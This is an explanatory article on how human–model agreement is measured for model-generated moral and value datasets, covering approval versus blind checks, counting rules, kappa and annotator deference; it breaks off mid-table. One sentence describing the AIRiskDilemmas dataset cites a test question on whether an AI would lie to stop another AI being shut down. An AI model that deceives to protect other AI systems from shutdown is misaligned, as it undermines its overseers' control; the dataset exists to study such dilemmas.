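# Human–model agreement rates in model-generated moral and value datasets

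## What an agreement figure measures

Researchers need many moral questions to study how language models handle them, and writing the questions by hand is slow and expensive. Many research groups now have a language model write the situations, label them, or both. The resulting model-generated datasets may contain dilemmas with two possible actions, lists of the values at stake in a situation, or personas (descriptions of invented people) and their preferences. Other researchers use these datasets to test or train models, so a wrong label can make a test score inaccurate or teach a model the wrong answer.

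The builders usually ask people to check part of the dataset, the validation sample, and report how often the people and the model agree. One dataset can have several agreement figures, depending on what people are asked and how their answers are counted. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports three for ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties that OpenAI's model GPT-4 attached to everyday situations. All three annotators called an output good 91% of the time, 97% of the individual answers were "good", and people in a separate survey personally agreed with the outputs 81% of the time.

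### From a seed to a labelled dilemma

Take an invented example. The builder starts from a seed, a short phrase for an ordinary act: "giving a customer a discount without permission". The builder then prompts the generator, the language model that will write the dataset, to turn the seed into a three-sentence dilemma, and gets this:

> Tomas works the till at a bakery. A regular customer who has just lost her job asks him to ring up a fresh loaf as yesterday's, at half price. Should he do it?

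The builder uses a second prompt to get the values at stake and the valence of each: whether it supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. The generator returns kindness (supports), honesty (opposes), loyalty to the bakery's owner (opposes) and fairness (opposes). The label for fairness is arguable. Fairness to the customers who pay full price counts against the discount, but someone could think it fair to charge less to a person with no income, and then "either" would be the better label. The builder repeats this for thousands of seeds, filters the output, and sends a sample to human annotators.

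Real pipelines have more steps. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) took its seeds from Social Chemistry, an existing collection of everyday acts and the norms around them. The researchers picked acts they expected people to disagree about. GPT-4 wrote one dilemma per seed, over 50,000 in all. For each dilemma, it then wrote a story of about 80 words on what could go wrong with each of the two actions, and listed the people affected, the values that moved each of them, and a reason for every value. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, sorted the remaining dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each, which left 1,360. None of this filtering tested whether the labels were right, so only the human check does that.

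These datasets differ in which parts people wrote and which parts a model wrote. ValuePrism contains 31,000 situations, filtered from 1.3 million that visitors had typed into the public demo of an earlier moral-judgement model. GPT-4 wrote everything else. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) used versions of GPT-4o to write scenarios, actions, consequences and moral precepts. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) uses 307 dilemmas, some written by people and some by GPT-5.

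The check covers only a sample because of its cost. Sorensen and colleagues paid $1,043.80 to generate all of ValuePrism and $4,680 to have crowdworkers check a tenth of it.

### What to know before reading the figure

Medicine has a checklist for this. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, used the first 13 of its 15 points to describe how they had assembled biopsy slides for a study of how far pathologists agree. The points include who the raters were, how the researchers drew the sample, and whether the raters worked blind and independently. For a moral dataset, the questions that matter most are these:

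- What did the annotators see: the bare dilemma, or the dilemma with the generator's label and perhaps its explanation as well?
- What question did they answer? It may not have concerned the labels at all. Chiu and colleagues paired generated dilemmas with real posts from a Reddit forum, 90 pairs in total, and judged whether the two were similar.
- Who were they? Sorensen and colleagues hired crowdworkers for ValuePrism, *Beyond Ethical Alignment* drew on a pool of eight people at graduate level or above, and Chiu and colleagues did the judging themselves.
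- How many items did they check, and how did the builders pick them? If people approve 85 of 100 randomly drawn items, the 95% interval for the whole dataset runs from about 77% to 91%. With 850 of 1,000 it runs from about 83% to 87%.
- How did the builders combine several people's answers into one percentage?
- Did they throw out the rejected items before they counted?

Oster and colleagues proposed adding a point about how researchers arrive at the reference diagnosis, the answer that counts as correct. The medical comparison fails here because researchers can check a radiologist's reading of a mammogram by waiting two years to see whether cancer develops, but no later event will settle whether Tomas should have rung up the cheap loaf.

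### Three designs

In an approval check, annotators see the model's label and say whether it is right. ValuePrism's main check showed annotators each value with GPT-4's explanation of it and asked them to respond to the line "This output is good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable). Yes or no?" The instructions told them to consider whether someone else could find the explanation reasonable even if they themselves disagreed. An approval check can show that annotators find a label defensible, but not that they would have chosen it unprompted or that no better label was available.

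In blind relabelling, annotators label items without seeing the model's labels, and researchers then compare the two sets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* for 229 one-line descriptions of moral acts, most of them from published psychology studies. A language model had rated each act on a five-level scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, and three people then rated them without seeing its ratings. Blind relabelling can show how often people and the model independently reach the same label, but not who is wrong when they differ, because a vague category or a careless annotator can produce the same disagreement as a bad label.

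In an own-verdict check, annotators say what they themselves think is right (should Tomas do it?), and researchers compare the answers with each other or with the model's. This can show how widely people share a judgement and how often the model agrees with the majority. It cannot show that the majority is correct, so a model that disagrees with the majority has not necessarily made a mistake. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which collected three people's verdicts on each item, treats the majority label only as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

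The label "fairness: opposes" shows how much results can differ between designs. The same person could approve it as reasonable, choose "either" when labelling blind, and think that Tomas should give the discount anyway. These answers are consistent, but the first agrees with the model's label, the second does not, and the third is not about the label.

Two experiments have measured how seeing a model's label affects annotators' choices, though neither used moral data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Their tags overlapped with GPT-4's at a rate of 40% when they worked without suggestions, and at 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's tags, depending on how the tags were displayed.

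A model's suggestions can sway experts as well as crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy specialists assigned topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. Working alone, they assigned about 44% of the topics that the model had assigned; when they reviewed the model's suggestions, they assigned about 71%. The study had only four specialists and four transcripts, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

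Some of the rise may be legitimate, since a reader can overlook a theme and recognise it once someone points it out. Neither experiment separates this from deference. Still, an approval rate will probably be higher than the agreement rate that blind relabelling of the same items would give. These two experiments cannot show how much higher it is for moral labels.

### Turning answers into a percentage

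Suppose three annotators check 100 labels and call each one "good" or "not good". All three approve 85 labels, two approve 10, one approves 4, and nobody approves the last one. The same 300 answers give three different rates:

| Rate | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | items that all three approve | 85 / 100 | 85% |
| Individual | single answers that approve | (85×3 + 10×2 + 4×1) / 300 | 93% |
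| Majority | items that at least two approve | (85 + 10) / 100 | 95% |

The unanimous rate is always the lowest of the three, and adding annotators can only lower it, because each new person might say no. The rule can matter as much as the design. In the unassisted group that Schroeder and colleagues studied, overlap was 40% when three of five votes were required, 24% when four were required and 8% when all five were.

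Removing the five labels that most annotators rejected raises the unanimous rate to 89% (85 of 95), the individual rate to 96% and the majority rate to 100%, without any new answers. Researchers can have good reasons to remove items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses only those dilemmas from an earlier dataset, MoralChoice, on which annotators had agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the moral rule in question. This suits an experiment that needs clear cases, but agreement among the remaining items doesn't describe the original set. Removal also eliminates errors only from the labels that people checked. If the 100 labels were a random sample from 10,000, roughly 500 more like the five rejects remain in the unchecked part. They count towards the residual label error, the share of labels still wrong in the dataset as released.

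### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labels match, whether the labels come from a person and the model or from two people. In the example, two annotators agree on about 91% of items on average, because all three pairs match on the 86 items where the annotators are unanimous and one of the three pairs matches on each of the other 14.

The kappa statistic discounts the agreement that chance would produce. Its formula is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), a form that *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes as common to many agreement coefficients. Expected agreement is the agreement that would arise if people gave the same overall mix of answers without looking at the items. Since 93% of the answers in the example are "good", expected agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%, and kappa is (0.907 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), about 0.28. A kappa of 1 is perfect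 agreement and 0 is chance level. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, cite a convention that classes any kappa under 0.4 as discord, which seems an odd label for the example because the three people answered "good" for nearly every item.

Chance agreement rises as "good" answers come to dominate. In ValuePrism's main check, 97% of answers were "good", so two people answering at random in that proportion would match 94% of the time. The annotators barely did better than that, with a kappa of 0.04. They rarely disagreed, but their few rejections fell on different items, almost as if at random. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms in social media comments, kappa was exactly zero in some subsets where one annotator gave the same answer every time.

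When annotators reject few labels and rarely reject the same ones, their check gives little evidence that they could tell a bad label from a good one. A near-zero kappa raises this doubt, which the agreement percentage doesn't show, but it doesn't prove that the labels are bad.

### Fine labels and contested items

Two features of the dataset also affect the figure. One is label granularity, the number of categories or levels a label distinguishes. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's five-level ratings with the median of their three annotators. The two matched exactly on 207 of 229 acts, or 90.4%. If a rating one level away also counts as a match, the score is 228 of 229, or 99.6%. Coarser labels make agreement easier. Someone guessing at random with equal odds matches half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five. If the generator could only have chosen "supports"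 or "opposes" for Tomas, the dispute over fairness might never have shown up in the data.

An agreement figure also depends on the share of contested items, on which informed people give different answers. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) had three people annotate 100 items from DailyDilemmas. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 83% to 89% of the time on a descriptive label, the status of the person in the dilemma. They agreed on which action was right only 65% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four labelling tasks and found that the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a human annotator was how much the humans disagreed among themselves.

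Chiu and colleagues looked for seeds that divide people, so DailyDilemmas should produce a match rate of roughly 65% on what to do. The same rate on the descriptive label would mean that the annotators had not understood the question or that the items were too vague to label.

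## Checks in which people approve or reject the model's label

Approval checks are quick because annotators only have to judge an existing answer. Three datasets about values and moral choices rely on them, with reported results of 91% for ValuePrism, 88% for Value-Informed Actions and 4.25 out of 5 for AIRiskDilemmas. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the annotators answered different questions and their answers were counted differently.

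### ValuePrism's main check

GPT-4 listed about seven values, rights and duties for each situation in ValuePrism, and gave each one a valence and an explanation of one to three sentences. For the main check, Sorensen and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each item from 3,000 of the situations, roughly 21,000 items.

The form had two yes/no questions per item, one on whether the output was good and one on whether GPT-4 had the valence right. For the first, the instructions told annotators to go with their instincts if they were unsure, and not to worry if they found no bad examples, because "it might just be the luck of the draw".

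| Question | All three said yes | Single answers that were yes | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output good? | 91% | 97% | 0.04 |
| Is the valence right? | 87% | 95% | 0.12 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of the statistic that works for more than two annotators.)

For the valence question, annotators had to judge the label "based on the provided explanation", so the 95% mostly measures whether GPT-4's labels match its own explanations. Suppose GPT-4 had labelled fairness as opposing Tomas's discount and had explained that the discount is unfair to customers who pay full price. An annotator who thinks fairness can both support and oppose the discount should still say yes, because the label fits the explanation.

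Kaleido, a model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, produced an easily spotted mismatch between explanation and label for a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut in. Its explanation was that honking could show respect for other people on the road, but it labelled respect as opposing the honking.

Annotators seldom objected to the same item, as both the low kappas and the percentages show. Three percent of the answers to the "good" question were no. If no two annotators had ever rejected the same item, 9% of items would have had one rejection and all three annotators would have approved the other 91%, which is the reported figure. If all three had always rejected the same items, they would have unanimously approved 97%. For valence, the corresponding figures are 85% and 95%, and the reported 87% is close to the lower one.

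Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the lopsided answers, but lopsided answers don't necessarily lower kappa. If the three annotators had agreed on which 3% of items were bad, kappa would have been 1.

Annotators could also tick a box to say that a value, right or duty was missing, and write a few words about it. They did so 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues take this as a sign that people found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had left out. Annotators may also have skipped the box because it was the only part of the form that required writing. In the researchers' separate survey of 613 people, which had a question devoted to missing perspectives, 30% of responses reported one. To test coverage without crowdworkers, the researchers searched ValuePrism for the 41 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches for 97.5% of them. That is good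 evidence that the dataset as a whole is broad, but weak evidence that the list for any one situation is complete.

### The same questions for weaker models

A 97% approval rate means more if annotators also reject bad output. Sorensen and colleagues have some evidence on this from a similar check of their own Kaleido models, which they trained in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The check covered 698 values, rights and duties from 100 situations kept out of the training data. Three annotators judged the relevance of each one, and the explanation and valence that each Kaleido model and GPT-4 produced for it, giving about 38,000 answers in all.

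| System | Explanation approved | Valence approved | Valence differs from GPT-4's label (whole test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 93.1% | – |
| Kaleido, 11 billion | 94.8% | 92.6% | 18.1% |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 92.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% |
| Kaleido, 770 million | 90.3% | 90.3% | 20.8% |
| Kaleido, 220 million | 86.9% | 86.3% | 25.5% |
| Kaleido, 60 million | 75.9% | 72.3% | 40.3% |

People rejected more than a quarter of the smallest model's valence labels, so they were not approving everything. But such a small model's errors are probably blatant, and people who catch them could still miss GPT-4's subtler ones.

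The last column points to a weakness of approval checks, which is that people may approve conflicting labels for the same item. The largest Kaleido model chose a different valence from GPT-4 on 18.1% of the test items. "Supports", "opposes" and "either" are mutually exclusive, so if annotators had accepted at most one of two conflicting labels, their rejection rates for the two systems would have added up to at least 18.1%. They add up to 14.3%. For all five Kaleido models, the sum is four to six points below the rate of disagreement with GPT-4, so annotators probably approved both labels on some items. This argument is rough because the last column covers about 22,000 test items and the approvals only 698 of them. Each system also wrote its own explanation, which might have made its own label look right, but that is how the weakness could arise. With a suitable explanation, people may approve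 "supports" on one form and "either" on another.

Sorensen and colleagues also report how often two annotators gave the same answer, with all six systems pooled: 90.3% for relevance (kappa 0.073), 84.2% for explanations (0.180) and 86.0% for valence (0.345). These are not approval rates, because two annotators who both say no also agree. The approval rates can be estimated from the agreement expected by chance, which is (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For valence, that is (0.860 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345), or 0.786. Two people would agree that often by chance if each said yes 88% of the time, which matches the average of the valence column above. The same calculation gives approval rates of 89% for explanations, which also matches its column average, and 94% for relevance.

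Relevance scores highest partly because annotators judged the same GPT-4-written values for all six systems, while the explanations and valences they judged included output from the weak models.

When Sorensen and colleagues asked people to choose between two lists, agreement fell much further. Two annotators compared Kaleido's values, rights and duties with GPT-4's for each of 200 situations, without seeing explanations or valences. They agreed on which list was more accurate only 46% of the time, or 54% excluding ties. People had approved nearly everything GPT-4 wrote for ValuePrism, but in this comparison they more often judged the lists from the three largest Kaleido models to be more accurate than GPT-4's.

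### Actions written for twelve countries

An action is harder to get right than a one-word value because it has to fit a value, a country and a topic. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) used a language model to write 14,784 actions for the Value-Informed Actions dataset. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each combination, the model wrote one action by someone who holds the value and one by someone who rejects it. For "social power" in health, for example, the person who holds the value chooses the family's doctor and makes sure everyone complies. The model also highlighted the words that expressed the value and explained the connection.

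To check the result, Shen and colleagues recruited 27 people, three from each of nine countries. Each trio judged ten randomly chosen items about its own country, and the majority decided. They judged whether the action matched the stance on the value (correctness), was free of harmful or offensive content, had enough detail, and was plausible.

| Country (10 items each) | Harmless | Correct | Plausible | Sufficient |
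|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 50% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| India | 60% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Philippines | 70% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Australia | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| United Kingdom | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Canada | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| France | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Germany | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| United States | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| All 90 items | 80% | 88% | 92% | 89% |
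| Two AI experts (earlier check) | 96% | 93% | 100% | 94% |

With ten items per country, one item changes a country's figure by ten points, so most differences between individual countries could be due to chance. Egypt's 50% for harmlessness has a 95% interval from about 24% to 76%. Pooling countries makes comparisons slightly more reliable. Annotators from Egypt, India and the Philippines found 18 of 30 items harmless (60%), against 54 of 60 (90%) in the other six countries, a gap too large to be explained by chance alone. For correctness, the same groups approved 25 of 30 (83%) and 54 of 60 (90%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

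The harmlessness gap has at least two possible explanations. The model may write more offensive actions when the prompt names Egypt or India, or annotators there may apply a stricter standard. Shen and colleagues cannot tell which, because annotators rated only their own country's items. They also did not test any items for Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, which make up a quarter of the dataset.

A low harmlessness score also doesn't mean the label is wrong. Half of the dataset consists of actions by people who reject a value, and an accurate portrait of someone who rejects equality will often be discriminatory. For "social power" in German politics, the model described someone who interrupts others and dominates debates, which matches the value well even though it is unkind.

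The experts' higher scores come from an earlier stage of the work and from different items. Shen and colleagues drafted eight prompts and had two AI experts rate 80 actions from each. Scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Four prompts scored between 44% and 51%, and the other four between 88% and 92%. The experts then rated the output of the best two on all four criteria, and the last row shows their scores for the winner. Because that prompt was chosen for its high scores, those scores are probably slightly inflated.

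The counting rule differs too. The experts' unrounded correctness score, 93.125%, is 149 out of 160, which fits two people each judging 80 actions, with each answer counted separately. Majority voting usually gives a higher rate than separate answers when most people approve, so the 27 annotators' rates should have been higher, but they were lower on every measure. For correctness, the interval around the annotators' 88% of 90 items runs from 79% to 93%, and the experts' figure is at its upper edge. For harmlessness, the interval is 71% to 87%, and the experts' 96% is well outside it. The two AI researchers seem to have been poor, or at least more lenient, judges of what people in nine countries would find offensive.

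Plausibility is the least clear of the four criteria. Shen and colleagues report it as a rating of the explanation, but define it as whether the action is realistic and feasible. When a majority of French raters found four of ten items implausible, they may have been objecting to the explanation or to the action.

### Support on a five-point scale

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AIRiskDilemmas, a dataset of dilemmas faced by AI systems instead of people. They started from 1,040 short yes/no questions, such as whether an AI would lie to stop another AI from being shut off. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these for the dataset. Claude then listed the values behind the two possible actions in each dilemma and sorted them into 16 classes, such as truthfulness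 and care.

Two crowdworkers checked the values for 150 of the dilemmas (5%). They rated how far each value supported its action, from 1 (strongly opposes) to 5 (strongly supports). The mean rating was 4.25, with a standard deviation of 0.90. Their weighted kappa, an agreement measure that gives partial credit for close ratings, was 0.61.

It's tempting to convert 4.25 out of 5 into 85% and put it beside ValuePrism's 91%. But the mean doesn't determine how many values the annotators approved. Here are three invented sets of ratings, each with a mean of 4.25 and a standard deviation of 0.90:

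| Rating | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (strongly supports) | 56% | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 13% | 43% | 53% |
| 3 | 31% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 (strongly opposes) | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| **Share rated 4 or 5** | **69%** | **89%** | **94%** |

In set A, nobody thinks any value opposes its action, but almost a third of the ratings are neutral. In set B, a tenth of the values have the wrong valence. The real ratings could resemble any of these sets. If Chiu and colleagues had reported the share of ratings at each level, readers could have chosen their own cut-off and calculated an approval rate.

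The kappa measures the two annotators' agreement with each other, not with Claude. If both had given the same value a rating of 1, kappa would have risen even though the ratings counted against Claude. Still, a kappa of 0.61 means that the annotators tended to give low ratings to the same values, which ValuePrism's annotators hardly did, so the two annotators' ratings help identify weak labels.

The raters also checked only part of the labelling. Chiu and colleagues base their results on the 16 classes, but rating how well "protecting patients" supports an action doesn't test whether Claude was right to put "protecting patients" in the care class.

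### Which kinds of item people approve most

Differences between item types are most trustworthy within a single study, where the same people judged the same material under the same rule.

| Item | Check | Approval | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value is good (relevant, sensible, reasonable) | ValuePrism, main | 97% | individual |
| Valence | ValuePrism, main | 95% | individual |
| Relevance | ValuePrism, six systems | about 94% | individual |
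| GPT-4's explanation | ValuePrism, six systems | 94.7% | individual |
| GPT-4's valence | ValuePrism, six systems | 93.1% | individual |
| Explanation (listed as plausibility) | Value-Informed Actions | 92% | majority |
| Action matches value | Value-Informed Actions | 88% | majority |
| Action is harmless | Value-Informed Actions | 80% | majority |

In ValuePrism's main check, people approved values about two points more often than valences, and with about 60,000 answers to each question, this gap is not due to sampling error. In the other check, explanations scored at least as high as valences for all six systems, but GPT-4's gap of 1.6 points on 698 items is weak evidence of a difference. In Value-Informed Actions, harmlessness scored lower than correctness by seven items out of 90.

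Kappa differs more between item types than the approval rate does. In both ValuePrism checks, it was higher for valence than for relevance (0.12 vs. 0.04 in one and 0.345 vs. 0.073 in the other). When one annotator rejects a valence label, others tend to reject it too, probably because a label that contradicts its explanation is an obvious mistake. Whether a value such as honesty is relevant enough to mention depends more on personal judgment.

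Comparisons across studies are weaker. Actions were approved less often than values, and the counting rule makes the gap look smaller than it is. ValuePrism's unanimous and individual rates together imply that a majority approved at least 98% of its values, even allowing for rounding, so the majority approval rates are at least 98% for values and 88% for actions. This fits the idea that an action can be wrong in more ways than a value can. But the two studies used different prompts, annotators, instructions and subject matter, and any of these could account for a ten-point gap. AIRiskDilemmas can't be included in the comparison without an approval rate.

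### How far the label sways the answer

All of these annotators saw the model's answer before giving their own, so some of their approval may be deference to the model. Experiments on subjective tasks mostly support this, though none tested a check quite like ValuePrism's.

The most thorough study, by Schroeder and colleagues, found that crowdworkers' tags overlapped with GPT-4's about twice as much when they could see GPT-4's tags. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 annotators. Some annotators saw the suggestions as a plain list, some saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the tags already highlighted on the form. Overlap was above 80% in all three groups, so knowing the tags came from an AI didn't put people off. All five annotators on an item backed 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided, and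 38% when the form highlighted them. Annotators with suggestions failed the attention questions about as often as those without, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

Seeing the model's tags raised agreement most on themes where people and the model had disagreed most. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on each theme with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the model misses correct tags or adds wrong ones. For "discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both unaided annotators and annotators who had seen its tags. For "health education and support", its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Part of this pattern arises because low scores have more room to rise. Still, if moral labels behave the same way, showing people the model's label would hardly change the agreement rate for theft and property rights, but could change it a lot for Tomas and fairness.

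Two experiments asked people for their own verdicts on moral dilemmas, rather than to approve or reject a model's label. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing. Among those who got an argument with the advice, 70% endorsed pushing after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Among those who got the advice without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how far advice in either direction shifted people's verdicts. The analysis included only the 1,269 people who could recall who had advised them and what the advice was, which may have widened the gap.

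Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, included a control group. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 trolley-type dilemmas. On 12 of them, either six actors on a video call or a synthetic voice posing as an AI gave answers that most people there would reject. The voice swayed people about as much as the actors did if it added a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, but clearly less if it gave only the answer. The size of the shift is hard to interpret because the researchers scored conformity as closeness to reference answers from the control group, even though they had written the scripted answers to contradict that group.

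These two experiments conflict on whether reasons make a model's answer more persuasive. This matters for ValuePrism because its annotators read an explanation beside every label. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who use language models to label data, participants who saw the model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and with each other, than participants who didn't. This supports Venerina and colleagues' result.

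*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), however, reports that agreement between annotators barely changed when they worked without hints from a model. The annotators were labelling a dataset of hateful posts that combine text and images. Their kappa was 0.59 with hints, and 0.57 when the same annotators labelled 500 new posts without them. If the hints had been pulling everyone towards the same answer, agreement should have dropped more. But the hints covered the text and the image separately, while the annotators had to judge the combination, so the hints did not give them the answer. The annotators may also have picked up the model's habits before they labelled the new posts.

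*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) used a method closer to an approval check. Two annotators corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer. A study with two annotators and 40 texts is weak evidence against an experiment with 410 annotators.

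The effort of rejecting a label also affects how often people approve it, even when the right answer is not a matter of opinion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI's readings of emissions figures from tables in company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong answers. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference, but people sceptical of AI caught more mistakes than people who liked it. On ValuePrism's form, a no took one click, the same as a yes, so effort probably didn't inflate the 97%, though it probably did lower the 0.35%.

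Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. This concern applies to the kappa of 0.61 for AIRiskDilemmas, though the rating scale may have reduced the problem, since people reluctant to reject a label outright could give it a 3.

Researchers in other areas have started to collect each person's label both before and after showing them the model's. *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents handle faulty tools, had three people label 100 recordings of agents. The interface locked each person's labels before revealing the automatic ones, and the blind labels served as the main validation. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a sentence reveals about its speaker, also showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement, and cites the experiments by Schroeder and colleagues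 and by Choi and colleagues as the reason. Its annotators had overlooked some examples that the model identified, such as an Italian remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian. A change after the reveal can therefore be a correction or deference to the model, and the design counts the changes without distinguishing between the two.

Deliberately wrong labels would help distinguish real agreement from automatic approval, and Sorensen and colleagues already had some. To train Kaleido to judge relevance, they paired situations with values that GPT-4 had written for other situations. Mixing a few hundred of these pairs into the main check would have shown how often crowdworkers approve a value that doesn't fit the situation.

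## Checks in which people label the items without seeing the model's answer

People who see the model's answer may defer to it, which can inflate the approval rate. Blind relabelling removes this effect but takes longer, so validation samples tend to be small. A match rate of 87% could mean that the model is faulty or that the questions are hard, so researchers usually compare it with how often two people working separately give the same answer.

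### Five foundations and five levels for 229 acts

The 229 one-line moral acts mentioned earlier belong to Moral Composition Arena, a benchmark that tests how a language model weighs several acts by the same person. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first presented it as Moral Trolley Arena in *Every Act Has Its Price*. Each act is labeled with an intensity level from −2 to +2 and one of the five categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

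A language model assigned the intensity labels. It received the text of each act, an ID and a scale with an example for every level: poisoning a neighbour's dog to make it suffer (−2), hitting a friend in a quarrel (−1), having a juice at the gym (0), giving back a lost wallet with its money untouched (+1), and saving a stranger from a fire and being badly burned (+2). The model was instructed to treat the scale as absolute, so a minor lapse stays at −1 even if it is the worst act in the batch.

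Zhang and colleagues do not say who assigned the foundation labels. They took 94 acts from a published set of Moral Foundations Theory vignettes, which probably already had foundation labels. Another 55 came from two other psychology studies, and the researchers added 80 by hand, mostly to supply extreme cases. The foundation figure may therefore measure agreement between two groups of people, with no model involved.

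The first version of the check covered only intensity, for 69 acts. The median of three human ratings matched the model's rating on 60 of them (87.0%, 95% interval about 77% to 93%) and was one level off on the other nine. For the later version, three annotators labelled all 229 acts for both foundation and intensity, without seeing the existing labels or where the acts came from. The foundation was the majority choice, and the intensity was the median rating.

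| | Foundation (five categories) | Intensity (five levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's label matches the annotators' combined label | 198 of 229, 86.5% (81.4–90.3%) | 207 of 229, 90.4% (85.9–93.6%) |
| The same, allowing one level of difference | does not apply | 228 of 229, 99.6% (97.6–99.9%) |
| Two annotators match each other | 633 of 687 pairs, 92.1% (89.2–94.8%) | 610 of 687 pairs, 88.8% (85.4–91.8%) |

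Comparing the first row with the last makes the benchmark look better than it is, because a majority or median of three annotators is steadier than one person's answer. A label as good as a fourth annotator's should therefore match the majority or median more often than two annotators match each other. The published counts allow a fairer comparison, between the benchmark's label and each annotator separately. For intensity, the match rate is between 87% and 90%, depending on how often the model's rating matched that of an annotator who disagreed with the other two. Two annotators match 88.8% of the time, so the model's ratings are about as close to a person's as another person's are.

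For foundations, the same calculation gives 84% to 86%, compared with 92.1% between annotators. That gap is too large to be explained by the difficulty of the question, and on 20 of the 31 mismatched acts all three annotators agreed on a foundation other than the published one. Some of the published labels look odd. The benchmark puts issuing thousands of protective documents to persecuted people under loyalty, and a health worker volunteering on infectious wards in a deadly epidemic under sanctity. Many readers would put both under care. The researchers' ID for each of these acts includes a foundation and a level, which suggests that they looked for an act to fit a given foundation and level. If so, they chose the label before the act and may not have checked afterwards whether another foundation fitted better.

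### Exact matches, near misses and the number of levels

Of the 22 acts on which the model's intensity rating differed from the human median, 21 were one level apart. We should expect this when a scale divides continuous severity into levels. Two people can agree on how bad an act is but draw the line between "ordinary" and "extreme" in slightly different places, so they label an act near the line differently. The scale also defines −1 partly in terms of −2, as ordinary wrongdoing that does not rise to −2. For their labels to be two levels apart, two people would have to disagree by at least the width of a whole level.

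The epidemic volunteer is a likely case. The act's ID marks it as +2, but the model rated it +1. Risking one's life for strangers seems to fit the scale's "exceptional, often self-sacrificial virtue", although someone could see the volunteer as a health worker doing a job bravely.

Moral foundations have no order. Care is no nearer to loyalty than to sanctity, so every mismatch counts in full. ValuePrism's valence labels are partly ordered, with "either" between "supports" and "opposes". Two people who disagree over whether fairness opposes Tomas's discount or could go either way are therefore closer than two who choose "supports" and "opposes".

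The choice of statistic can change which task looks harder. Two annotators agreed more often on an act's foundation than on its intensity, and they flagged 15 acts as ambiguous in foundation and 33 in intensity. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.895 for foundation and 0.948 for intensity. For intensity, Zhang and colleagues used a version of alpha that penalises distant disagreements more than close ones, and nearly all the intensity disagreements were close.

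The quadratic weighted kappa between the model's ratings and the human median was higher still, at 0.969. On a five-level scale, a one-level miss counts one-sixteenth as much in this statistic as confusing −2 with +2. The statistic also tends to rise when the items are spread along the whole scale, and the 80 added acts include many at the extremes.

Here is an invented example. A model and a person rate ten things Tomas might do:

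| What Tomas does | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Sells bread that he knows will poison people | −2 | −2 |
| Empties the till and lets a colleague take the blame | −1 | −2 |
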